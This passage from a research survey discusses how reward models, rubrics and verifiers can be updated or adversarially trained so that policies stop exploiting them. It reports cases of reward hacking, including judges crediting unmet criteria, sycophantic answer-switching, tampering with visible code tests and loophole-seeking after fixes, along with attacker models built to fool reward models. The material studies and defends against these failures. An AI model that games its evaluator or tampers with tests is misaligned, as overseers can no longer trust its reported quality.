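The full correction is too expensive to calculate for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplified it. For squared error, their approximation is

correction(y) = −(r(y) − U(y)) × (size of the gradient of r at y)²

where U(y) is true quality. An output that the reward model overvalues gets a penalty, and one that it undervalues gets a bonus. The gradient term makes the correction larger where training on y would change the score more. They call training with this correction *foresighted policy optimisation*.

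The formula uses U(y), which developers don't know, so a second version, called *lookahead*, estimates the error from two successive reward models. If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the previous model had probably scored it too high. In the language-model experiment below, this estimate had the same sign as the real error 93% of the time.

They first tested the version that uses true quality, in a simulation where each output was a list of ten numbers and quality had one peak. The reward model was a small network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while the corrected policy ended close to it. The result held across five random seeds.

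Two ordinary changes also helped the standard method. Widening the reward model's layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Increasing the memory from one output to 500 did not reliably prevent it, but keeping every output let the policy approach the peak. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that keeping all the preference data worked best. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) similarly reports that a reward model became slightly worse when trained only on comparisons between the updated and previous policies. A developer who can train a larger reward model and keep every label may therefore have less need for the correction.

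The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the system trained it on the highest-scoring answer. In place of human judgement, the researchers used a frozen copy of the same Llama model, which gave higher ratings to text to which it assigned a higher probability. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

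| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with true preferences against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction with true preferences against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first row is not a fair test of foresight, because that version could consult the simulated true preferences when choosing among the eight answers and the standard method could not. The lookahead version had no such advantage, and its lead was small. The researchers report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, but a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both figures account only for chance differences between questions. Each method was trained only once, so how much the result would vary between runs is unknown.

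It is also unclear whether the standard policy collapsed in this experiment, since the researchers compared the trained policies with each other and not with the original Llama model. The evidence for collapse comes mainly from the small simulations, where the reward model was too simple for the task.

### Three rounds of collecting mistakes

A more thorough approach would be to look for everything the evaluator gets wrong, whether or not the current policy produces it, and add it to the training data. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) worked out how much this could improve a model under generous assumptions. They were studying benchmarks to which people keep adding examples that fool the latest models, but the theory covers any classifier, including a verifier that accepts or rejects outputs. Their basic loop has three steps.

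1. Developers fit a classifier to the current data, with an error rate of at most e on those data.
2. Annotators find all the cases that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Developers build the next dataset by mixing the original data with the mistakes of every classifier so far, in equal shares.

At the end, the classifiers vote on each case. If every classifier fitted its data perfectly, three rounds would be enough. Each classifier would be right on every case its predecessors got wrong, so no two would be wrong on the same case, and the majority of three would always be correct.

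With imperfect classifiers, three rounds reduce the error from order e to order e². The proof is short if the original data represent all the cases of interest. The first classifier is wrong on at most a fraction e of cases. Its mistakes make up half of the second dataset, and the second classifier's error on that dataset is at most e, so it can be wrong on at most 2e of those mistakes. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most e × 2e = 2e² of all cases. The same argument gives 3e² for the first and third classifiers and 6e² for the second and third. The vote fails only when at least two classifiers are wrong, so its error is at most 2e² + 3e² + 6e² = 11e².

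When the original error e is 1%, the bound is 0.11%, about a ninth as large. When e is 10%, the bound is 11%, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

Further rounds may not help much. Shirali and colleagues proved that for any number of rounds, and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases in which the error stays at or above e²/8. Later rounds may still lower the error within the wide gap between 11e² and e²/8, but they cannot guarantee another improvement like the one from e to e².

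### How the loop loses earlier cases

Later classifiers can fail on cases that earlier ones got right, even though the loop never deletes data, because each round's data becomes a smaller share of the dataset. By round 20, the dataset has 20 equal parts, so a classifier allowed 5% error could get one whole part wrong and still meet its target. Keeping an archive, as some co-evolution methods do with past opponents, does not prevent this failure if each entry has too little weight.

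The proof of the lower limit uses a pattern of errors that is harder to correct, in which every classifier fails on the same small core of cases and on a larger group that differs each time. With e = 10%, the core makes up only 5% of each classifier's mistakes. When developers add those mistakes to the data, the core still has so little weight that the next classifier can fail on it again using at most half of its error allowance. Voting does not help, because all the classifiers are wrong about the core.

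This is a worst case, so the researchers tested how often something like it happens. They ran the loop 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They kept only examples that a first network had classified correctly, so that a perfect solution existed. On average, the error fell at first but never reached zero. Runs that resembled the worst case in their early rounds tended to end with higher error (the correlation was 0.46 for the photographs and 0.68 for the sentences). The voting error in those early rounds was almost no help in predicting the final result.

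Wolf and colleagues' gains also shrank after three rounds, but they trained a policy that was itself changing against reward models, so their plateau may have different causes.

### Label noise and a more elaborate design

Noisy labels make the loop worse. Suppose 4% of cases have labels decided by a coin flip. Any classifier will disagree with half of these labels, or 2% of all cases. If it is wrong on another 1% of cases, two thirds of the mistakes that annotators collect are noise. Each round adds more of these noisy cases, because no classifier can learn to predict a coin flip. Shirali and colleagues proved that when the noisy share is larger than e, such cases soon make up a substantial part of the data, and classifiers trained on them may do badly on everything else. Chat preference labels are probably much noisier than in this example, since raters often disagree about which answer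 is better.

A more complex design can beat the e² limit. It runs the three-round loop three times, treats each run's vote as a single classifier, and adds that classifier's mistakes to the starting data for the next run. A final vote among the three runs has an error of order e³. For e = 1%, ignoring constants, that is one case in a million instead of one in ten thousand. But the design takes nine rounds of fitting, and the researchers proved that it cannot guarantee an error below order e³. They note that no real dynamic benchmark had run for more than 20 rounds, so adding another layer, which would take 27, is hardly practical.

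### What changes for a reward model

A policy trained against a reward model mostly finds outputs that score too highly, so raters get little chance to correct scores that are too low. If the reward model underrates worked examples, for instance, the policy may never write any for raters to judge. Shirali and colleagues instead assume that annotators find every mistake in proportion to how common it is.

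The theory also assumes unlimited data, a fixed range of cases and about the same error rate in every round. But a policy's answers change from round to round. Bai and colleagues found that good answers became harder to tell apart, and if that happens, the error rate may rise. Reward models learn scores from pairs of answers, not yes-or-no labels, and developers usually use only the latest model. Wolf and colleagues tried combining the scores of all earlier reward models, which is the nearest equivalent to a vote.

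The most important difference between using an evaluator as a benchmark and using it in a search may be how much a rare mistake matters. A benchmark with an error rate of one in 10,000 is excellent for most purposes. But a search that draws 10,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will encounter about one such mistake on average, and will choose that answer if the evaluator overvalues it enough. A policy trained on that choice will produce more answers like it.

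## Updating rubrics and verifiers during training

Developers have to retrain a reward model to change it, but they can change a rubric by editing its text. A language model can do this editing at every training step, adding or rewriting criteria as soon as the policy's answers reveal a gap in the rubric. Developers can also retrain a verifier alongside the policy whose work it checks.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

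A judge model reads an answer and decides whether it meets each criterion. The reward is usually the combined weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight available. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7. Criteria for unwanted behaviour can carry negative weights.

Most of the systems below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect on the policy. A useful rubric therefore needs criteria that separate the policy's current answers, which change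 during training.

### What happens when the rubric stays fixed

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how far a policy exploits a fixed rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a single model as the training judge. A panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 iterations apart. The researchers took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the last checkpoint and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

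With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. GPT-OSS-120B was a better judge. Before training, it agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% for medical questions and 76% for science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

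Part of the rise may occur because the policy has fewer criteria left that it can learn to actually meet. Mistakes then make up more of the new credits even if the number of mistakes stays constant. But the policy trained with the weaker judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

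The researchers sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29%, the answer matched the topic but not the specific claim. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policy was producing more of the same mistakes rather than new kinds.

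A better judge cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred it to the original model, while judges that rated overall quality without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy improved mostly in completeness and declined in accuracy, concision and relevance.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the same benchmark answers. On HealthBench-Hard, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score reached 31%. That score then fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%, widening the gap from 29 points to 44. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the stronger judge's score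 fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

Their remedy, dropout, varies the rubric without adding criteria. At each step, the reward ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, the same ones for every answer in the group, so that no shortcut works every time. The drop on ResearchQA shrank from 21.5 points to 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Dropout would also be a good baseline for methods that write new criteria, since some of their benefit may come from varying the rubric. The experiments described below did not include that comparison.

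Grading by stronger judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require them. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weaker judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, although the training reward kept rising. They propose this as a signal to stop training, but developers could also use it to decide when to revise the rubric.

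### New criteria from the latest answers

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) continuously revised rubrics while training an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions online and write long answers with citations. Their method, which they call evolving rubrics, has five steps.

1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question and passes the results to GPT-4.1, which writes a set of permanent criteria.
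2. At each training step, the policy researches and answers each question in the batch several times.
3. GPT-4.1 reads these answers, the search results behind them and the current rubric, and writes up to five temporary criteria. Some reward strengths that the rubric has missed, and others penalise faults. It can also decide that the rubric needs nothing new.
4. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every answer on all the criteria, and the system updates the policy.
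5. The system deletes any temporary criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps those at the top, up to a fixed number.

GPT-4.1 reviews every question in every batch, so a new criterion can be added even when no fault has occurred. In a demonstration with a single question, which asked for a survey paper, some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. The system added a criterion against irrelevant code, and such answers became rarer.

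Step 5 keeps the rubric short, but it can rank useful criteria low or delete them. If four of eight answers meet a criterion, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.5, and if only one does, it is 0.33. A criterion against a new exploit that appears in one answer out of eight therefore ranks below any criterion that splits the group evenly, even one the judge grades at random. The system also deletes criteria that every answer meets. Once the policy stops writing code, the rule against code no longer separates the answers and is deleted. If the code returned, GPT-4.1 would have to detect it again.

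The full training run raised the average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of that gain did not depend on updating the rubric. In a test on three of the benchmarks, training with only the permanent criteria gave scores at most 2 points lower, although the gap was widening as training went on. The permanent criteria already contained information from the web, so the temporary ones may have had less to add.

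*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to a human-written rubric during training by comparing answers from two policies. At each step, the current policy and a control policy, either the original or the one from the previous step, each generate eight answers to a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in eight pairs, lists the differences that the rubric does not cover, and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria. In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so only the human-written criteria carry over.

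Their reason is that a rubric captures only some of the criteria that determine true quality. They prove that the resulting error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion lowers this limit. The proof assumes that the judge grades correctly and that every added criterion belongs to true quality. If o3-mini generates one that does not, the error can grow.

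These experiments also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which before training won 30.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following. Training on the human-written rubrics raised this to 46.4%, and adding new criteria raised it to 54–55%. After correcting for answer length, the three figures are 28.2%, 28.0% and 30.4–31.5%. Most of the apparent improvement under either kind of rubric therefore seems to come from longer answers, but the new criteria brought a small gain that length does not explain. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with definite answers, the new criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to about 38%.

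Showing o3-mini pairs of answers also worked better than showing it one answer at a time. Criteria from single answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate only to 48.1%, and GPQA-Diamond accuracy fell below the original model's.

### Comparing the best answer with a reference

Two answers from the same policy, or from similar policies, may differ in ways that have little to do with quality. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the policy's answers with an anchor response, a reference answer from a stronger model.

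1. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt with the rubric in view. Two other models check it, and the researchers keep only the prompts on which both approve.
2. At each training step, the policy writes several answers to each prompt in the batch, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores them.
3. The judge takes the highest-scoring answer, where exploitation is most likely, and compares it with the reference on each criterion that it met.
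4. If the answer met a criterion through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a rule against the trick. An answer that breaks such a rule gets a reward of zero, however well it does otherwise.
5. If the judge finds no trick, it picks the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a new or stricter criterion. This can be something the policy's answer did better, so the reference does not set a ceiling.

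In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The policy replied with Python code. The reference answer was a broadcast script, so the judge added a rule that the script must not be a computer program. In another case, a criterion required detailed examples of how music affects plant growth, and the judge tightened it to require at least two named studies.

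A revised rubric takes effect the next time its prompt comes up. With 9,000 prompts and 96 in each batch, that is about 94 steps later, so each rubric changes only about three times in a run of 300 steps. Like a retrained reward model, the revised rubric is based on an earlier version of the policy. Li and colleagues think training rewards dipped around steps 100 and 200 partly because the policy was then graded against stricter criteria on prompts it had seen before.

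Under fixed rubrics, the policy's win rate against the reference answers peaked near step 100 and then fell. Under CARE, it was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%. In all three repeat runs, the win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. Because the reference answers had guided the training, the researchers also compared the policy with Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which had played no part in it. The win rate against Qwen3-8B-Thinking rose from 16% before training to 69%.

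CARE scored 10.7 on Arena-Hard-2.0, a test of difficult requests, while training the same base model to imitate the reference answers scored 1.3, so the policy did not simply copy GPT-4.1. The same experiments included the method of Rezaei and colleagues, which beat fixed rubrics on Arena-Hard-2.0 (3.2 against 2.0) but did worse on InfoBench, a test of detailed instructions (79.0 against 81.2).

### Revising criteria that the judge misreads

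New criteria do little good if the judge gives credit to answers that don't meet them. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and removed the content that earned it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived, and the judge marked the criterion as met even though the answer only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions.

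Fan and Yoon's system has the judge score each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content, and it uses the lowest of the three scores. The rubric stays fixed for a stage of training, then the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often. A language model also proposes clearer wording for ambiguous criteria. The system accepts a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on answers set aside for this check, and if a separate review finds that the meaning has not changed.

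The method raised the accuracy score of a 4-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench-Hard from 8.8 to 13.0. Freezing both the rubric's wording and its weights lowered the score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. A new policy trained on the finished rubric, with no further updates to the rubric, scored 9.0, below the 10.6 from ordinary training with a fixed rubric.

This result counts against the idea that updating will gradually produce a better evaluator. The final rubric may have become specialised, emphasising faults that matter only after a policy has mastered the basics. If so, the updates suited the rubric to one policy as it improved, without making it a better measure of quality in general. However, each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be partly chance.

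The four methods differ in when they revise the rubric and what the revision costs.

| Method | When the rubric changes | Who writes the change, and from what | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | At every step | GPT-4.1, from several answers and their search results | One call to GPT-4.1 per question, and more criteria to score |
| Rezaei and colleagues | At every step | o3-mini, from eight pairs of answers | Eight comparisons and eight control answers per prompt, and about eight more criteria to score |
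| Li and colleagues | At every step, for use on the next pass | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, from the top answer and a reference | Training steps 41% longer, and one reference answer per prompt |
| Fan and Yoon | Between stages, if the revision passes its checks | A language model, from the policy's recent answers | Judgements by a reference panel on held-out answers |

### Verifiers that learn from harder proofs

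Rubrics suit open-ended questions, where an answer can be partly good. A mathematical proof needs a verifier that can find a single fatal error in a long argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and a verifier that looks for errors in them. The model also learns to find and fix problems in its proofs before submitting them.

As the prover improves, its proofs become harder to check, and the verifier needs new training examples of similar difficulty. Human experts could label these proofs, but slowly. DeepSeek, the company behind the system, instead uses more computation to verify each hard proof, then retrains the verifier with the result as the label. Training alternates between improving the verifier and using it to improve the prover.

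Extra computation can produce labels better than the verifier's usual judgement. Suppose a single check finds a subtle error 30% of the time. Eight independent checks would then find it at least once 94% of the time. Retraining the verifier on the resulting labels can teach it to catch such errors in one check instead of eight.

False alarms also accumulate. If each check wrongly reports an error in 5% of sound proofs, eight independent checks will raise at least one false alarm for 34% of them. DeepSeek addresses invented errors with *meta-verification*, a further check on whether the problems the verifier reports are real.

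The procedure depends on the verifier detecting each kind of error at least occasionally. If it never detects a certain kind of gap, a proof whose only flaw is such a gap will pass all eight checks, and adding more checks won't help. The proof then gets the label "correct", and retraining on that label reinforces the verifier's mistake.

Training a model to solve problems better does not reliably make it a better verifier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models of three sizes to solve mathematics problems and tested how well they could judge another model's solutions. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% for the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest. When they instead trained the models to judge their own solutions, all three improved, to 62.3%, 65.7%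 and 69.5%.

Training the models to judge also helped them solve problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, models trained only as judges solved about as many problems as models trained only as solvers, and wrote shorter solutions. The labels came from comparing the models' answers with known correct ones, so this method works only for problems whose correct answers are known.

### One model as policy and judge

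Developers may not need a separate evaluator if one model can both answer and judge. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single 7-billion-parameter model as both "player" and "referee", so that its judgement could change along with its answers. The training data combined open-ended instructions, reasoning problems with checkable answers, and preference pairs.

The combined model scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 35.7 on a set of reasoning tests, while a similar policy trained against a separate reward model scored 42.2 and 32.7. The combined model was also a slightly better judge than the reward model it replaced, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

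These results suggest that a separate reward model is unnecessary, at least at this size. But the training mix included preference pairs, which gave the evaluator a standard other than its own judgments, so the results do not show that a model can do without outside preference data.

### Closing one loophole at a time

Developers add a rule against a trick only after the policy has used it. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to relying on such fixes. If a system's objective ranks an undesirable option X highest and developers add a penalty meant to exclude it, the system may next choose X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

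Suppose an honest answer earns 0.80 under a rubric. An answer that praises itself earns 0.95, one with a list of vague examples earns 0.92, and one that only hints at a required fact earns 0.88. Penalising self-praise moves the policy to vague examples, and penalising those moves it to hints. The honest answer scores highest only after a third fix penalises hints too. The number of fixes needed depends on how many loopholes score above the best honest answer and whether each fix closes one or many.

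One reply is to write general rules in advance. Li and colleagues tested this by adding two generic criteria against exploitation to a fixed rubric. The win rate held up longer than with the fixed rubric alone but began to decline after about step 220, as we would expect if the objection is right.

Another approach is to make the criteria so demanding that shortcuts no longer raise the score. Requiring two named studies, for example, lowers the score of every kind of vague answer. In CARE, sharpening criteria without repairing exploited ones worked very well at first, but the win rate peaked around step 200 and then fell. Repairing without sharpening kept the win rate fairly stable at a lower level. Only the combination was still improving after 300 steps.

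How strictly the system enforces a repair also matters. When Li and colleagues treated the new rules as ordinary criteria, so that an answer could make up for breaking one by scoring well on others, the repair-only version's score on Arena-Hard-2.0 fell from 5.3 to 3.4. Giving zero reward to any answer that breaks a rule prevents this, but makes a mistaken rule much more harmful.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same few kinds of mistake persist throughout training, which supports both sides. After a rule is added for one prompt, the policy can still exploit the same kind of mistake on others. But developers can work directly on a few kinds of mistake, and replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger judge cut the number of wrongly credited criteria to about a seventh.

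CARE shows that repairs can stay ahead of exploitation for 300 steps. That run is too short to tell whether the policy would eventually have no loopholes left to exploit, especially since each prompt came up only about three times. None of these methods trains an opponent to look for loopholes before the policy finds them.

### When policy and judge share a mistake

A loophole that the judge cannot recognise is worse, because nothing triggers a repair. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that such loopholes can arise because any evaluator gives the same score to some answers that differ in true quality, such as a valid proof and a convincing fabrication. The policy moves towards whichever is easier to produce, and an evaluator that adapts to the policy's outputs may come to treat that kind of answer as normal. The experiments on rubrics test only parts of this hypothesis.

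Updating a rubric can be worse than leaving it alone if the judge's errors go into the new rules. The clearest evidence comes from a version of CARE that repaired exploited criteria without reference answers, so the judge had to rely on its own knowledge. When two stronger models audited its decisions about exploitation, both agreed with 65% of them, compared with 95% when the judge had a reference. The policy trained this way scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 from a rubric that never changed, although it did better on Arena-Hard-2.0 (4.4 against 2.0). These results show that an unaided judge makes bad repairs, but they don't show that the judge and the policy had settled on the same shortcut.

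The usual solution is to give the evaluator information that the policy does not control. CARE uses reference answers, MetaRubric uses a panel's judgements on held-out answers, and Chen and colleagues use known solutions. These sources have limits. GPT-4.1 was much stronger than the policies it guided, but developers training the most capable models have no stronger model to write the references.

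But the evaluator may not have to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues repeated part of their training using Qwen3-8B, the model their policy started from, both to judge and to write the new criteria. After 1,000 steps, the average benchmark score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when the GPT models did both jobs. People had written or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, so the gain did not just reflect the judge's own opinion. However, the judge was a fixed copy, so it could not change along with the policy.

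URPO's referee can drift because it shares its parameters with the player. Its preference pairs and checkable problems should limit this drift to some extent. But RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so a good score there does not show that the referee would detect a new shortcut in the player's latest answers.

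## Training an evaluator against an adversary

CARE and similar methods repair a rubric after the policy has begun to exploit it. In adversarial training, developers try to find the evaluator's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. They train or prompt a second model, the adversary, to produce outputs that the evaluator overrates, then train the evaluator to reject them.

### Two players and one score

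As a formula, the objective is

min over evaluators, max over adversaries: average of [score(y) − true quality(y)]

where the adversary writes the outputs y. The adversary looks for the largest overestimates, and developers want an evaluator for which even those are small. On its own, this objective has a useless solution. An evaluator that gives every output the lowest possible score never overrates anything. The evaluator therefore also needs good outputs that it must keep scoring highly.

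Generative adversarial networks have both parts. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced them in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A *generator* G turns random noise z into imitations of real data, such as photographs, and a *discriminator* D estimates the probability that a sample is real. Both play for the same value:

V = average of log D(x) over real samples x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over imitations

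Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives each sample a probability p/(p + q) of being real, where p is how common the sample is in the real data and q is how common it is among the imitations. A kind of image that is three times as common in the real data as among the imitations gets 0.75. If the generator copies the real distribution perfectly, every sample gets 0.5.

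With unlimited capacity, this game provably leads the generator to the real distribution. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains why the proof does not cover actual training. The proof assumes that each player can change its function directly, but developers can only adjust a neural network's parameters, which removes the convexity the proof needs.

A generative adversarial network doesn't need people to label its training images, because developers know which images the generator made. Evaluators for language models are harder to train this way. An answer written to win a high score may be a good answer, so training requires some way to tell which of the adversary's outputs are bad. The methods differ mostly in how they identify the bad outputs.

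### Why the players may circle

A very small game shows how such training can fail to settle. Let x be the bonus that an evaluator gives for length, and let y be the number of sentences by which the policy's answers exceed the ideal length (negative if they fall short). The policy tries to raise the product xy and the evaluator tries to lower it. The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, with no bonus and answers of the right length. If both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

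new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x

Squaring and adding the two lines gives 1.01 × (x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. The players spiral outward, completing a circuit about every 63 steps. A bonus for length produces long answers, long answers turn the bonus into a penalty, the penalty produces short answers, and short answers bring back the bonus. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that the game diverges at any step size.

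*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the usual remedies: letting the players take turns, giving the discriminator extra steps, penalising extreme settings (regularisation), and *extra-gradient* updates. In an extra-gradient update, both players work out where an ordinary step would take them, then step from their current position using the slopes at that new point. *Optimistic* updates extrapolate from the last two slopes to save some of this work. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) cites proofs that both methods converge on games like this one, with the distance to the solution shrinking by a roughly constant factor per step.

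| Training rule, with steps of 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps, starting from x = 1, y = 0 |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | stays within 3% of 1 and never settles |
| Extra-gradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic updates | 0.61 |
| Both move at once, with a weak penalty pulling x and y towards zero | 0.61 |

The penalty works here because zero happens to be the right answer. In RLHF, a KL penalty pulls the policy towards its starting point, which is usually not the best policy. These results don't guarantee anything for large networks, but developers have adopted most of the remedies.

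### Using disagreement as the label

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked ordinary chat reward models without collecting new human labels. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model in place of ground truth.

1. Developers take the target reward model and a second one. In the simulated experiments, both learned from the same preferences but saw them in a different order.
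2. They train an attacker, which starts as an ordinary chat model. If the target scores the attacker's answer above the chat model's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus about ten times the second model's score. Otherwise, it receives a large penalty.
3. They keep only the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
4. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer that scored above average, and label the ordinary answer as better.
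5. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack that.

The method assumes that strong disagreement means low quality. In a simulation with a gold reward model, this held only for the attacker's answers, where the correlation between disagreement and gold scores was −0.70. On ordinary answers it was −0.05.

The attack also worked on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human annotators, who did not know which method had produced each answer, confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of sampled pairs. Many of these answers contained obviously malformed or irrelevant text.

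Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Their best scores in the simulation were only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that their scores began to decline later. The whole procedure took 672 hours of A100 time, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

After two rounds, the attack stopped succeeding. The reward model may have become robust, or it may still have flaws that this attacker couldn't find.

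The attacker's reward points to the second explanation. If the target scores an answer 2, the attacker's reward is 2 + 20 = 22 when the second model scores it −2, but 2 − 20 = −18 when the second model also scores it 2. The attacker therefore learns to avoid answers that both models overrate, and two models trained on the same preferences will share many errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss these shared errors. They also found that adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, and suspect that the attacker's outputs were too similar.

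Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, later tested policies trained with Adv-RM on failures that reward models tend to share. One was sycophancy, which they measured as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate was 34% before reinforcement learning, 68% after training with an ordinary reward model and 48% with Adv-RM. The reward model had become more robust, but a silent attacker was clearly no proof that it was safe to optimise. (Beigi and colleagues ran Adv-RM as a baseline for a rival method, so its developers might have got more out of it.)

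### Reading the reward model's internal state

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, the *Auditor*. The Auditor takes in the reward model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes on the way to a score, and estimates the probability that an answer got its score without exploiting the reward model. Its opponent, the *Hacker*, is a language model that gets a higher reward when the reward model scores its answer highly and the Auditor judges it unlikely to be an exploit.

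The genuine examples are answers that people preferred and that the researchers also checked with task-specific measures. The examples of exploitation come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring answers are good. The researchers therefore select only answers that score higher than the human-preferred answer and differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction in the reward model's internal space. This filter worked about as well as labels from task-specific checks. The Auditor's *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a random genuine answer above a random exploit, was 0.82 with the filter, 0.80 with the checked labels and 0.74 without any filter.

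Three devices keep the game stable. The Auditor trains only while the Hacker is evading it, so neither gets far ahead. The Auditor's training data also retains a store of past exploits that it failed to catch. The Hacker plays against a moving average of the Auditor, which shifts only 0.5% of the way towards the latest version at each update.

Afterwards, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy. They multiply the policy's reward by the Auditor's probability raised to a power of 2 or 3. With a power of 2, an answer that the Auditor rates 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward, and one rated 0.2 keeps 4%. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model. In the coding task, the policy could solve the problem or tamper with the visible tests.

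| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the Auditor's estimate | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Without the Auditor (fourth row), the Hacker's examples reduce exploitation more than Adv-RM's do, but they also reduce helpfulness somewhat. Adding the Auditor restores most of the lost helpfulness.

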